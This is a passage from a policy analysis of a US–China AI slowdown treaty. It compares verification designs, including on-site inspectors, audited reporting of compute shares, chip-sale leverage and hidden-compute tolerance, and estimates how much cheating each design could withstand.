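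*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes checking such promises with human inspectors inside each country's AI companies. Inspectors would read work logs, code and internal messages and question employees, so the two countries would not have to wait for new monitoring devices. The main drawback is that companies would reveal trade secrets, though Choussat and Khoja reply that governments can already steal many of them. The proposal still relies on chip records and satellites to find hidden projects.

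AI Futures Project would start with American rules and extend them abroad later, partly because Chinese companies learn from American models and would slow down if American companies did. Gan's simulations suggest that the choice of rule matters. In them, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. It falls to 41% if only the leader limits capability research to 5% of its compute and uses 25% for safety. But it rises to 87% if only the leader delays using new models in research, because this slows the leader most near the end, when the follower can catch up and the danger is greatest.

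Dean and Larsen have worked out how companies could report their shares of compute. Each company would log every job its chips run, with details such as the user, the type of chip and the data. It would convert the chips' hours into a common unit, work out how much went to improving AI capabilities, and publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. In one example, capability research takes 66% of a company's compute without a slowdown and 20% with one.

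Dean and Larsen think companies could cheat this basic scheme too easily, but estimate that stronger auditing could limit the gap between reported and actual compute use to about 6%. This figure is not the chance that an auditor would miss a violation, and it does not cover data centers that a state has hidden.

If the error is 6% of the company's compute, a company that reports spending 20% on capability research might be spending 26%. By the rough rule used earlier to relate compute to speed, its progress would be 2.1 times slower than without a slowdown, instead of 2.5 times. The same error would matter more under a limit of 5%, where the company would be 4.0 times slower instead of 7.5.

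Stricter limits on research also reduce a compliant company's lead over a hidden project. Under a 20% limit, a company with ten million H100-equivalents could use two million for capability research, four times as many as a hidden project with 500,000. Under a 5% limit, it could use only 500,000, the same number as the hidden project. Governments that expect large hidden projects should therefore trace more of the world's chips before they adopt the strictest limits.

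### Using trade as leverage

A government can also use trade to limit what a suspected cheater gains. Salib and Simon Goldstein want the United States to be ready to throttle trade with China to secure a mutual slowdown. After a deal, the United States could apply this approach to AI chips by selling them in installments and stopping if China refused an inspection. If China had hidden 100,000 chips but was importing 500,000 a year, stopping sales for a year would deprive it of five times as many chips as it had hidden. The United States could resume sales if the suspicion proved false.

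The threat to stop selling chips to China would weaken as China made more of its own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) finds that American chip sales do not appear to be changing China's effort to replace foreign technology. Stopping sales would not affect chips China had already hidden. China could also respond by restricting exports that American companies need, such as rare earths.

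### How much hidden compute, and for how long?

The table compares the designs under the assumptions used above. For a dismantled chip supply, dangerous AI is again assumed to take 10^29 FLOP at signing, and a fifth of the hidden chips are assumed to fail each year.

| Design | Hidden compute it could tolerate | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Wide margin | 100,000 H100s | 1 to 4 years, depending on algorithms |
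| Plan A | 1.5% of the world's chips, or 3 million in the scenario's 2029 | more than a decade, if the treaty holds |
| Dismantled chip supply | 100,000 H100s | 5 years if algorithms improve threefold a year, 24 if 1.5-fold |
| Readiness to restart | a rival's whole program, if monitors find it within months | up to 19 months in Gan's main example |
| 20% limit on capability research | less than 2 million H100s, against a company with 10 million | as long as the company keeps its lead in research compute |
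| Trade leverage | no fixed amount, since it only slows growth | until the cheater can make enough chips itself |

Plan A tolerates the most hidden compute, but this estimate comes from the plan itself and assumes that nobody steals a leading model. If the treaty collapsed, Plan A would leave the largest stock of chips available for a race. Limiting the chip supply makes a collapse less dangerous but makes a hidden project relatively more powerful. A government that expects its monitors to miss a million chips therefore has more reason to choose Plan A. A government that is confident of finding all but a few thousand, but doubts that the treaty will last, would be safer with fewer chips in the world.
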